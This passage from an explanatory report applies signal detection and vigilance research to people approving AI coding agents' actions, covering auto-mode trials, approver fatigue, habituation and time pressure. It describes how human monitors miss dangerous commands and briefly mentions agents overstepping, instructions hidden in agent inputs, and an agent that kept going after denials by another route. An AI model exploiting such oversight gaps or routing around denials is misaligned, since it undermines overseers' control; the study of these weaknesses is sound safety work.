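In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, with no feedback during the long stretches in between. People kept the lower threshold for reporting a target from the bursts and found more of the rare targets, but they also made more false alarms.

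The 2013 study of airport screeners tested the same remedy. After three blocks with few threats and no feedback, the screeners did one block with 50% threats and full feedback, followed by another with few threats. They found more threats in the last block than in the first three, and their criterion was lower. All the screeners did the blocks in this order, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

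Caruso and colleagues found larger criterion shifts in studies that gave feedback after every answer, probably because nearly all of it confirms that "absent" was right. An approval system that reported "no harm detected" after every approved action might likewise shift reviewers further toward approving.

Planted test items can be spread over the whole session instead of concentrated in one burst. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), people searched for a T among Ls. The experimenters planted a target in some trials and told people afterwards whether they had found it, which reduced misses. A second experiment used two rare targets, T and O, and varied how often each was planted. The benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter had been planted, so practice with one target gave limited help in finding the other. Similarly, planting fake deletions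 might do little to help approvers detect stolen credentials.

Planted items that are too easy to spot may backfire by teaching approvers to look too briefly. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, experimenters controlled how long people had to look before a target appeared. When targets appeared after two seconds, people gave up on displays without a target over three seconds (25%) sooner than in a control experiment without this manipulation.

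*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity in simulated breast screening compared with having two people read each image. This is a demanding comparison because a second reader doubles the work. Planted tests might still help an organisation that can't afford two approvers.

Misleading feedback also moves the threshold. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which people found more rare targets after researchers told them that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. In a 2025 mammogram task by Melina Kunar and colleagues, exaggerated reports of misses made people report cancer too readily. Approvers who discovered such a deception might stop believing real warnings, and the false alarms it caused would be as harmful as any others.

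A remedy that moves only c is worth using when the organisation can tolerate the extra false alarms. Take an approver with a d′ of 1.8 who sees 1,000 requests, one of them harmful. If planted tests lower her criterion from 1.5 to 1.0, her chance of catching the harmful request rises from 27% to 46%, but she will also deny about 29 harmless requests instead of about eight. That is about 110 extra false alarms for each extra harmful request caught, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 110 times as bad as a false alarm. The time spent on the tests raises that threshold further.

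Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when targets earned different rewards, although prevalence had a stronger influence than reward.

Training on harmless items is a more promising way to raise d′. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted object and then searched simulated bags for threats. Across four experiments, they searched effectively by ruling out objects they knew were safe, and their sensitivity improved. The method suits rare and varied threats because nobody has to predict what the next one will look like. A developer could learn the scripts, servers and scheduled jobs that her project normally uses, so that an unfamiliar one would stand out even if she had never seen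 an attack.

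## What happens over a long series of prompts?

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code on most of its plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a trial of 1,053 paid testers. The trial also shows how the chance of catching a dangerous command changed as the number of prompts increased.

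### One dangerous command per session

A research vendor recruited the testers, who did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic also ran auto mode on the same commands, and it blocked 937 (89%).

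| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester denied** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Anthropic reports the counts of 800 and 6, and the other two follow from the totals. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Even if testers had kept up the early rate throughout, they would have caught only about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline accounts for about 36 of their 910 misses.

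Several things could explain why even the early rate was so low. The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad command could not damage anything they cared about. Each saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, and people miss a larger share of threats when threats are rare, even when nothing else changes. Players of the browser game caught about two-thirds of threats, but they expected threats and saw them constantly. Some testers may also have already been in the habit of clicking Yes from earlier work with agents.

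The decline should be interpreted with some caution because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the trial compares different people at different points rather than following each person over time. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when the command appeared. If testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented after prompt 50, and part of the drop would reflect the mix of testers. The late group was also fairly small. Assuming that no stretch of the session had a higher catch rate than the start, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that fewer than about 300 testers saw the command after prompt 50.

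Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, was more reserved. It reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it entirely believable that people approve too readily, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

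### What people do outside the trial

Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (the earlier post gave 93%) but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes this difference as a sign that many users approve permission prompts by reflex.

People may read plans more carefully than prompts, but the difference in rejection rates can't establish that, because someone who reads both with the same care could produce both rates. Suppose someone rejects 80% of what they would object to on reflection and 2% of everything else. They will reject 3% of prompts if 1.3% are objectionable, and 39% of plans if 47% are. A figure like 47% isn't absurd, because a plan is a draft that people expect to revise.

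The 97% leaves out many actions that would have produced a prompt if the user had not opted out. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover whole programming languages such as Python, so they allow almost anything. Also, 62% of users had either used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off.

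Developers report the same drift in themselves. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of 107 respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster, and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so differences in the work or in what triggers a flag could explain some of the gap.

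### Three ways to fall from 17% to 5%

The trial has no published false alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can calculate their d′ or c from it. Suppose they denied 3% of harmless prompts, the rate at which users in the field deny prompts of any kind. With a hit rate of 13.6%, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5. The real values could be quite different, because the testers and the users are different people doing different work.

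With the same d′ of 0.8 and a hit rate of 17%, testers would deny about 4% of harmless prompts early in the session. The table shows what each explanation of the decline predicts for that figure once the hit rate has fallen to 5%.

| Change during the session | Harmful denied | Harmless denied |
|---|---|---|
| None (early prompts) | 17% | 4.1% |
| c rises from 1.35 to 2.04 | 5% | 0.8% |
| d′ falls from 0.8 to 0.1, with the same false alarm rate | 5% | 4.1% |
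| Lapses increase | 5% | 1.2% |

If testers only became more reluctant to deny, their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless prompts they deny, would fall from about 4% to under 1%. If they only became worse at recognising danger, that rate would stay the same. If they only lapsed more often, their hit and false-alarm rates would fall by the same proportion. Lapses alone could explain the drop in detection only if about seven in ten of the people who would have caught the command early on had stopped reading by the time it appeared.

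A pure loss of sensitivity would be easy to detect from the false alarm rate. Telling a higher threshold from more lapses is harder, because the predicted false alarm rates are close, at 0.8% and 1.2%. That would take roughly 3,500 answers to harmless prompts from the late part of sessions, and more if each person's answers resemble one another. A trial with more than a thousand testers may already have produced that many. Response times would also help, because a person who answers a prompt with a long command in half a second can't have read it.

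Lapses could also make the d′ of 0.8 misleading. Players in the browser game caught 88% of obviously destructive commands. If the testers recognised danger equally well whenever they read a prompt, a hit rate of 13.6% would mean they read only about 15% of prompts. They would have to deny about 20% of the harmless prompts they read to deny 3% of harmless prompts overall. Their d′ while reading would be about 2. Clearer prompts would do little for such people, because they would still leave most prompts unread.

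### Lessons from vigilance experiments

Psychologists have studied similar declines since 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for occasional double steps. They noticed fewer of them after the first half hour. This decline in detection over the course of a monitoring task is called the vigilance decrement. The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

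For years, researchers mainly recorded how many signals people missed. When they began to count false alarms too, they disagreed about why people missed more signals as a watch went on. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people demanded more evidence over time before reporting a signal, with no loss of sensitivity (d′). Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found in the same year that d′ fell.

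Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that the result depends on the task. In one of his experiments, people listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks. Some had to notice a tone inside a burst of noise. Others heard a tone every time and had to notice when it was slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with their memory of the usual loudness. The sounds came either 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, as they would if the threshold rose. But d′ fell only when people had to rely on memory and the sounds came 30 times a minute.

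On this account, approvers should lose little sensitivity. They have to compare each request with a remembered task, but requests arrive slowly. Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt, roughly half the pace of Parasuraman's slow condition.

In 1995 Judi See and colleagues challenged the idea that losses of sensitivity were limited in this way. They combined results from 138 conditions in 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. Sensitivity declined in the great majority of conditions, by an average of 0.73 on a standardised scale. A faster pace produced larger losses in some kinds of task but not in others.

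David Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that many such losses were illusions. In easy tasks people make almost no false alarms, so a stricter threshold can lower the hit rate but has no room to lower the false alarm rate, and the calculated d′ falls. Studies of approval prompts can make the same error. If an approver's d′ stays at 2.5 while her c rises from 1.5 to 2.0, her hit rate falls from 40% to 23% and her false alarm rate from 0.3% to 0.06%. If each half of the study contains 50 harmless prompts, she will most likely deny none of them in either half. The log-linear correction then gives both halves the same false alarm rate, about 1%, and her measured d′ drops from 2.1 to 1.6.

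Thomson's group tested the argument by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For some participants, the other words included lures, which named creatures without four legs and produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to decline when the analysis included all the words. When it included only the targets and lures, the threshold still rose but sensitivity did not decline. A study of approvers could use harmless commands that look alarming, such as `rm -rf dist/`, as lures.

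Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues published a rebuttal to Thomson's group in 2017. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with them that Thomson's group ignored much of the earlier evidence. It also concludes that lapses, like very low false alarm rates, can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't.

### Separating lapses from a higher threshold

Varying the signal's strength makes lapses easier to identify. Plotting how often people report a signal against its strength usually gives an S-shaped curve. When people become more reluctant to report signals, the curve shifts toward stronger signals, but they still catch the strongest ones. When they become less sensitive, the curve gets flatter. More frequent lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't looking will miss even an unmistakable signal.

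McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, used this method to compare the first and last blocks of a visual task done by 99 young adults. They found evidence of all three changes. Later studies give the loss of sensitivity less support:

| Study | Higher threshold | More lapses | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | Yes | Yes | Yes |
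| Gyles and colleagues | Strong evidence | Decisive evidence | Very weak evidence |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Not as a general cause |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | Yes | Yes | No |

*A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021) repeated the experiment online and compared the first and last four minutes. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* (Román-Caballero and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed data from 553 people who had done a different task. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* used pairs of small visual probes whose separation varied, and also found a change in how often people guessed. *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement* (Skinner, Cook and colleagues, 2026) attributed the decline in another attention task to a shift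 in the threshold.

A rising threshold and more frequent lapses are therefore also the more likely explanations for the behavior of Anthropic's testers. Researchers could distinguish the two by running a trial with commands that range from slightly suspicious to catastrophic. If people late in a session missed `rm -rf /` about as often as a command to install a package with one wrong letter in its name, most of their misses would be lapses.

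An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, whereas the double step in Mackworth's vigilance task was brief enough that an observer who looked away missed it. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay visible, yet detections by Anthropic's testers did decline. The testers may have missed commands because they had formed a habit of pressing Yes, which removes the prompt and lets the work continue. This is closer to habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring, which also affects how people treat repeated security warnings.

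Changing expectations could also be involved. In a 1978 analysis of 30 studies, Andrew Craig found that observers often start out expecting too many signals and respond less as they learn how rare the signals are. An approver who begins the day expecting trouble and meets 50 harmless prompts might raise her threshold for the same reason. A break should help a tired approver, but it would not change how often she has learned to expect harm.

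Performance can also improve over a series of tasks. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing how those solutions had done, 51.4% in the next three. This is consistent with Mackworth's finding that feedback, unlike exhortation, helps, though practice may explain some of the gain and six tasks are far fewer than 50 prompts.

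### Habit or justified trust?

Over months, approvers might become less careful because they have stopped paying attention, or because they have learned from experience that the agent is reliable. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for such changes in public code projects. They followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews over seven months. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents. In each review, a person could approve the change, request alterations or only comment.

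The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, 52% of reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

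Reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests did not become shorter, which counts against the idea that they became easier to review. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. This is weak evidence against the explanation that the agents generally improved, because experience and date rise together for each reviewer and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer.

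Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They reason that if the trust were justified, approvals would rise without inspection falling. But comments are a poor measure of inspection. A reviewer who reads every line of a good change may have nothing to say about it, so better code would also bring more approvals and fewer comments. Reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, so the code they saw would improve as they gained experience. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

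The study did not measure code quality, which could distinguish habit from justified trust. A rise in the reviewer's threshold for rejecting changes is not enough to tell them apart, because the threshold should rise when bad changes become rarer. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 1.8, considers both errors equally bad, and sees submissions of which 20% are bad. At her ideal threshold, she misses 45% of the bad changes, and 10.5% of the changes she approves are bad. If the agent improves until only 10% of its submissions are bad, her ideal threshold rises and she misses 63% of the bad changes, but only 6.6% of the changes she approves are bad. If the agent has not improved and she raises her threshold by the same amount out of habit, that figure rises to 13.7%. Researchers could look for this difference by counting how many approved changes someone later had to undo or repair.

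Approvers who use agents for a long time might also lose knowledge they need. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended reliance on automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. Approvers would then have a lower d′ even when they were rested and reading carefully. The argument draws largely on research into other uses of AI and automation, and nobody has yet tracked an approver's d′ over months.

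### When asking more often makes people less safe

If each prompt wears down attention to later ones, an agent could ask too often for its own user's safety. Turan explored this with a simulation based on the 125 labelled agent actions described earlier. A language model with some fixed rules scores each action for risk, and every action above a chosen score goes to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

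r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything dangerous in the first 25 requests. After that, the chance of a catch falls by two percentage points with each request, until it reaches 20% at request 65 and stays there.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if the reviewer sees everything |
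|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer fewer actions lets some dangerous ones run without review, but it keeps the reviewer more reliable for the rest. While reliability is falling, each extra request lowers the chance of catching each later dangerous action sent for review by 2 percentage points. If ten more dangerous actions will be sent, the expected loss is 0.2 catches, so asking about an action with less than a 20% chance of being dangerous would lose more catches than it gains.

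Turan assumed this fatigue rather than measuring it, and says the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer makes no errors at first, never recovers from fatigue, and never denies a harmless request. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work.

In Anthropic's trial, the testers' hit rate fell by about 70% from its starting level, close to the 80% fall assumed in the simulation. The testers started at 17% and the simulated reviewer at 100%, but the lower start does not change the safest share of actions to send for review. Multiplying reliability by the same fraction at every point reduces the number of catches under every policy in proportion, so the same policy is still the best. However, the trial's two figures are not enough to tell whether the decline is gradual or sudden, and this could change which policy is best.

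The equation also makes reliability depend only on how many requests came before. If approvers become less reliable because they learn to expect no harm, as in Craig's account, the content of those requests matters too. Forty requests that include four real threats might then leave an approver more alert than twenty harmless ones, and a limit based on the number of requests would be the wrong one.

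## What does time pressure do?

People who answer faster usually make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. The formulas for d′ and c describe the evidence an approver has when she answers but leave out how long she took to gather it, so they can't explain the trade-off. Evidence accumulation models include both the evidence and the time taken to gather it.

### How evidence builds up

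Suppose an approver keeps a running total as she reads a request. Suspicious details push the total up, reassuring details push it down, and misreadings jolt it at random in either direction. The drift rate, v, is the average push per second, upward for a harmful request and downward for a harmless one. The noise, s, is the size of the random jolts. The total begins at a starting point, which may already lean toward one answer. She denies the request when the total reaches an upper boundary and approves it when the total reaches a lower one. If a deadline comes first, she has to answer based on the total so far.

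Take the deadline case, with a neutral starting point and a fixed reading time T. After T seconds the total averages +vT for harmful requests and −vT for harmless ones. The random jolts partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only with the square root of time, to s√T. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

d′ = 2vT/(s√T) = 2v√T/s

Halving the time multiplies d′ by √½, or about 0.71, which is a loss of 29%. Doubling d′ takes four times as long.

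Without a deadline, the boundaries limit accuracy instead. If they lie at +a and −a and the total starts midway, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²)). An approver with a d′ of 1.8 who moves both boundaries halfway toward the middle cuts her average decision time by about 72%. Her d′ falls to 0.9, even though she learns as much from each second of reading as before. A lower d′ under pressure is therefore weak evidence that someone has become worse at recognising danger.

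| Part of the model | What it means for an approver | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drift rate relative to noise | How well each second of reading separates harmful from harmless | Sensitivity |
| Starting point | A lean toward one answer before reading | Bias |
| Distance between the boundaries | How sure she wants to be before answering | Sensitivity, at the price of speed |
| Deadline | When she must answer, finished or not | Sensitivity, and often bias |
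| Time to notice the prompt and press a key | Time spent on something other than judging | Neither, except by using up the deadline |

### When more time stops helping

The square-root rule assumes that a request never runs out of new evidence. A one-line command does. Once the approver has read every word and recalled what each option does, another ten seconds of staring adds little, so a curve that levels off is more realistic:

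d′ = D[1 − exp(−T/τ)]

Here D is the highest d′ that the prompt allows, and τ is the time needed to get 63% of the way there.

Time has a different effect again when the evidence lies behind the command. The danger in `npm run analyze` is in a file, so the approver can't tell the malicious version from the ordinary one until she has opened the file and found the right line. The table compares hypothetical approvers who all have a d′ of 1.8 after 8 seconds. For the levelling curve, τ is 2 seconds, and opening the file takes 6 seconds.

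| Time per prompt | Square-root rule | Levelling off | File that takes 6 s to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 s | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 8 s | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 s | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 2 s | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 |

Cutting review time from 8 seconds to 4 reduces d′ by 29% under the square-root rule and by 12% on the levelling curve. When the evidence is in the file, it reduces d′ to zero, because 4 seconds is too short to check the file. An approver with 40 seconds for ten prompts of this last kind would do better to check six properly than to spend 4 seconds on each. If the tool printed the script inside the prompt, the approver could read it there, and even a partial reading could provide some evidence.

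In practice people open such files some of the time, and time pressure probably makes them do so less often. The approver described earlier, who opened the file for 30% of requests and denied a tenth of the rest on vague suspicion, had a d′ of 1.1. If a deadline made her open it for only 10% of requests, and she still denied a tenth of the rest, her d′ would be 0.46.

### Why hurry can also move the threshold

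Suppose the approver's starting point lies a distance b on the approval side of neutral, and at the deadline she denies if the total is above zero. Then

c = b/(s√T)

so halving the time raises c by 41%, although her initial lean hasn't changed. With less evidence to outweigh it, the same lean counts for more. Starting from the d′ of 1.8 and c of 0.66 of Yan's per-action group, half the time would give a d′ of 1.27 and a c of 0.93. The hit rate would drop from 60% to 38%, while the false alarm rate would stay at about 6%.

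β doesn't change at all in this example, because d′ falls by exactly as much as c rises. Keeping β constant is also what an ideal approver would do if the base rate and the costs stayed the same. A study that finds a higher c under time pressure has therefore not yet shown that people became careless or fell back on habit.

Habit could still add to the effect. When time runs out before the total reaches a boundary, the approver must still answer, and after hundreds of approvals the most likely answer is Yes. Suppose an approver with a d′ of 1.8 and a neutral threshold runs out of time on 40% of prompts, harmful and harmless alike. If she approves all of those, her measured d′ is 1.2 and her c is 0.63. Denying them all gives the same d′ but a c of −0.63. The same calculation applies to software that answers expired prompts automatically, so the default answer determines the direction of the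 bias.

Denying also usually takes more time than approving, because the approver may then have to explain herself, redirect the agent or judge its next attempt. If a false alarm is three times as harmful as usual in the hour before a release, ln β* rises by 1.1, and at a d′ of 1.8 the best criterion rises by 0.61. So an approver could become more lenient near a deadline by sensibly weighing the consequences for herself, even if habit plays no part. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations for approval prompts.

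### Experiments with a deadline

Phishing studies consistently find that time pressure lowers sensitivity. In *Email fraud*, Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019) had 224 university students and staff judge 36 emails, half of them phishing. Some worked at their own pace, taking about 10 to 15 minutes, and the others were told they had only five. Mean d′ was 1.19 without the limit and 1.00 with it, a loss of 16%. If the hurried group used the full five minutes, the square-root rule predicts a loss of 29% to 42%, so the levelling curve seems to fit emails better.

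Sturman, Valenzuela and colleagues (2023) likewise found higher sensitivity under lower time pressure in two experiments with 191 people each, reported in *The role of cue utilization in the detection of phishing emails*. Response bias depended on how many phishing features an email contained.

*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these deadline experiments. In it, 760 Americans judged 16 true and 16 false news headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Half had to judge each headline within 6 seconds or lose the bonus for it. This deadline was fairly mild, since the median answer in a pilot without a time limit took 6.9 seconds.

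For headlines people didn't recognise, d′ fell from 1.44 without the deadline to 1.17 with it, about what the square-root rule predicts for a third less time. Participants leaned toward calling headlines false, which corresponds to denying an agent's action. The lean was 0.39 without the deadline and 0.34 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A fixed starting point would have increased the lean to about 0.48, so these results don't fit that account.

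Participants' use of familiarity also fits poorly with the idea that hurried people fall back on what they know. Without a deadline, recognising a headline strongly shifted people toward calling it true, by 1.50 standard deviations. Under time pressure, this shift was 0.17 smaller. But recognising a headline is different from having pressed Yes two hundred times, and the experiment did not build up a habit of giving one answer.

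Sultan and colleagues describe results on response bias from other fields as mixed. In one study they discuss, Bago and colleagues had people judge headlines within 7 seconds while doing a second task, then revise their answers with no time limit. The revised answers were better mainly because people believed fewer false headlines, while their belief in true ones changed little. In approval terms, time pressure reduced hits but barely changed false alarms, which is the pattern a fixed lean toward approval produces. However, the second task could have caused part of this effect.

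Passport control is a closer match to approval, since harmful cases are rare and most people should pass. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, had 80 students compare 200 pairs of photographs, only 15 of which showed two different people. The target was an average of 10, 8, 6, 4 or 2 seconds per pair, and a picture of a queue and a speed gauge showed the students whether they were on course to meet it. They could spend longer on a hard pair and make up the time later. Half the students started with the slowest target and worked up to the fastest, and the other half did the reverse.

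d′ was lower at 4 and 2 seconds than at 10, and the criterion did not change significantly. In a second experiment, with 60 students and spoken prompts to hurry up, d′ again fell between 6 and 4 seconds, but this time the criterion also moved toward "same person", the answer that lets the traveller through. Each block contained only three or four mismatched pairs, so one person's hit rate could take very few values. That is too coarse to rule out a modest shift in the first experiment or to be sure of the one in the second.

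The order of the blocks mattered more than the deadlines. From the first block to the last in the first experiment, people caught fewer mismatches (74% falling to 53%) and accepted more true matches (66% rising to 81%). Those group averages give a d′ of 1.06 at the start and 0.95 at the end, while c rises from −0.12 to 0.40. Half of the students did the blocks in the opposite order, so the deadlines can't explain this change.

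A year earlier, Bindemann and colleagues used the same kind of display in *Matching Faces Against the Clock*, and their result shows why the order needs balancing. The time limit had no effect on the criterion when averaged over both orders, but the criterion changed strongly within each order. If the experiment had only ever made people go faster, a drift over the session would have looked like an effect of time pressure.

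### What people skip

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 participants either 5 or 10 seconds to search an X-ray image of a bag for a gun or a knife. Participants uncovered the image piece by piece by moving a small window over it, which allowed the study to record how much they inspected. With 5 seconds, they detected weapons less well, were more likely to miss one, and uncovered less of the bags that contained no weapon.

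Someone searching for a knife can stop as soon as they find one, so a deadline mainly shortens the searches that find nothing. For someone approving an AI agent's actions, those are the reviews that end in approval. Cutting them short makes the approver miss more harmful actions, just as giving up early does when harm is rare.

A trial that ran out of time counted as "no target", so slow searches for real weapons became misses, which made the deadline look more harmful. But three other participants, all in the 5-second group, were dropped because they stopped responding or decided without uncovering anything in the second half. In a study of approvers, that behavior would count as lapses, and leaving it out would make the deadline look less harmful than it was.

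Automated aids can reduce the harm done by time pressure. In a simulated medical search, Rieger and Manzey (*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*) found that high time pressure lowered sensitivity when people worked alone but not when they had a highly reliable aid. People with the aid also searched less, so they were probably following it without checking much. The timing of the advice may matter too. In a baggage task with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image, Rieger and Manzey (2020, *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*) found that an aid offset the effect of time pressure only if people saw its advice after inspecting the image themselves.

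*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) gave 129 people 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look at two faces and unlimited time to answer. After answering, they saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and they could then change their answers. They did so on 14.8% of trials after a 10-second look and 17.7% after a 2-second look. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because first answers after a shorter look were wrong more often and so disagreed with the system more often.

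Hurried people may also accept more of the system's mistakes, which would be more worrying. Hua and colleagues found no significant increase, but the system made only two mistakes per time condition. On those trials, seeing the wrong verdict reduced accuracy by 44% of its initial level after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

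### Busy people and people who hurry themselves

A deadline shortens T, while a second task probably lowers the drift rate, because the approver takes in less information per second. If supervising three agents halves her drift rate, then by the square-root rule she would need four times as long on each prompt to restore her original d′. She is unlikely to spend that long while two other agents are waiting.

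There is little direct evidence on workload. *Under Pressure, Even Trained Users Miss the Signs of Phishing* (2025), a blog post, describes a study led by Milena Head at McMaster University. People who had to remember longer numbers were less accurate at spotting phishing emails and less confident in their decisions. The post gives no false alarm rates, so the drop in accuracy could reflect a change in d′, in c or in both. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, say that oversight is especially hard for developers who supervise agents on several projects under time pressure. They say this in their introduction, and their study, based on interviews with 17 developers, did not measure it.

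People also rush when they have time to spare. When Fysh and Bindemann allowed 8 seconds per pair, students took about 3. Students in the earlier face-matching study took less than 2.5 seconds when they had 10. The students may not have cared much, or they may have underestimated the task, since most people are good at recognising faces they know and may expect to do as well with strangers. A developer who reads familiar commands all day could similarly underestimate how hard it is to judge an unfamiliar one.

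This limits what anyone can learn from the time *allowed*. In the first experiment, the students took about equally long to answer with targets of 6, 8 and 10 seconds, so similar accuracy at those targets doesn't show that 6 seconds of looking is enough. The similar times also suggest that removing a deadline, or forcing a pause before the Yes button works, won't by itself make people read. Research that Fysh and Bindemann cite found that passport officers take longer than students over such comparisons and are no more accurate. Some experts do benefit more than novices from extra time, though, so it seems to help people who know what to look for.

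### What practitioners say about rushing

Most approval prompts have no countdown, so the time pressure comes from the surrounding work. In interviews that Salerno and colleagues held between June and August 2026, one developer with three hours left to deliver described the approach as "I'm not going to read anything". The developer would let the agent generate the code, test it later, and ship it if it worked. Another often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

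The two developers take different shortcuts. The first postpones the check, which is tolerable for code that stays on a laptop until someone tests it, but doesn't help once the agent has sent a message or uploaded a password. The second answers a prompt after hardly any reading. In the accumulation model, when reading time, T, is near zero, d′ is also near zero and the answer depends almost entirely on the starting point.

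In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skipped reading the agent's displayed reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload. The question combined the three causes, so we can't tell how much of the skipping was due to time pressure. It also asked only about the reasoning text, and people can skip that but still read the command itself. People may also not notice or remember their fastest approvals.

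One interviewee's experience suggests why denying a request might seem a poor use of limited time. While debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this person refused several requests. The agent eventually stopped asking and carried on, apparently in another way. Salerno and colleagues point out that an agent that continues after a denial may simply have found a permitted alternative. But the user couldn't tell whether it had, and someone who expects the agent to respond to a denial by trying something else without explanation has less reason to spend a minute deciding whether to deny a request.

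They also warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. The accumulation model supports this warning. A tool that learned its rules from approvals made in the last hour before a release would learn mostly from the approver's starting point, and would keep applying that bias on days when she had time to read.

### The last seconds of the browser game

In the browser game described earlier, players missed more threats toward the end of a run. When scalex.dev grouped the runs by the number of commands completed, players in every group improved over the first couple of commands, then got worse again. Wauters suggests permission fatigue as an explanation, but adds that players may have rushed to fit in extra commands as the clock ran out.

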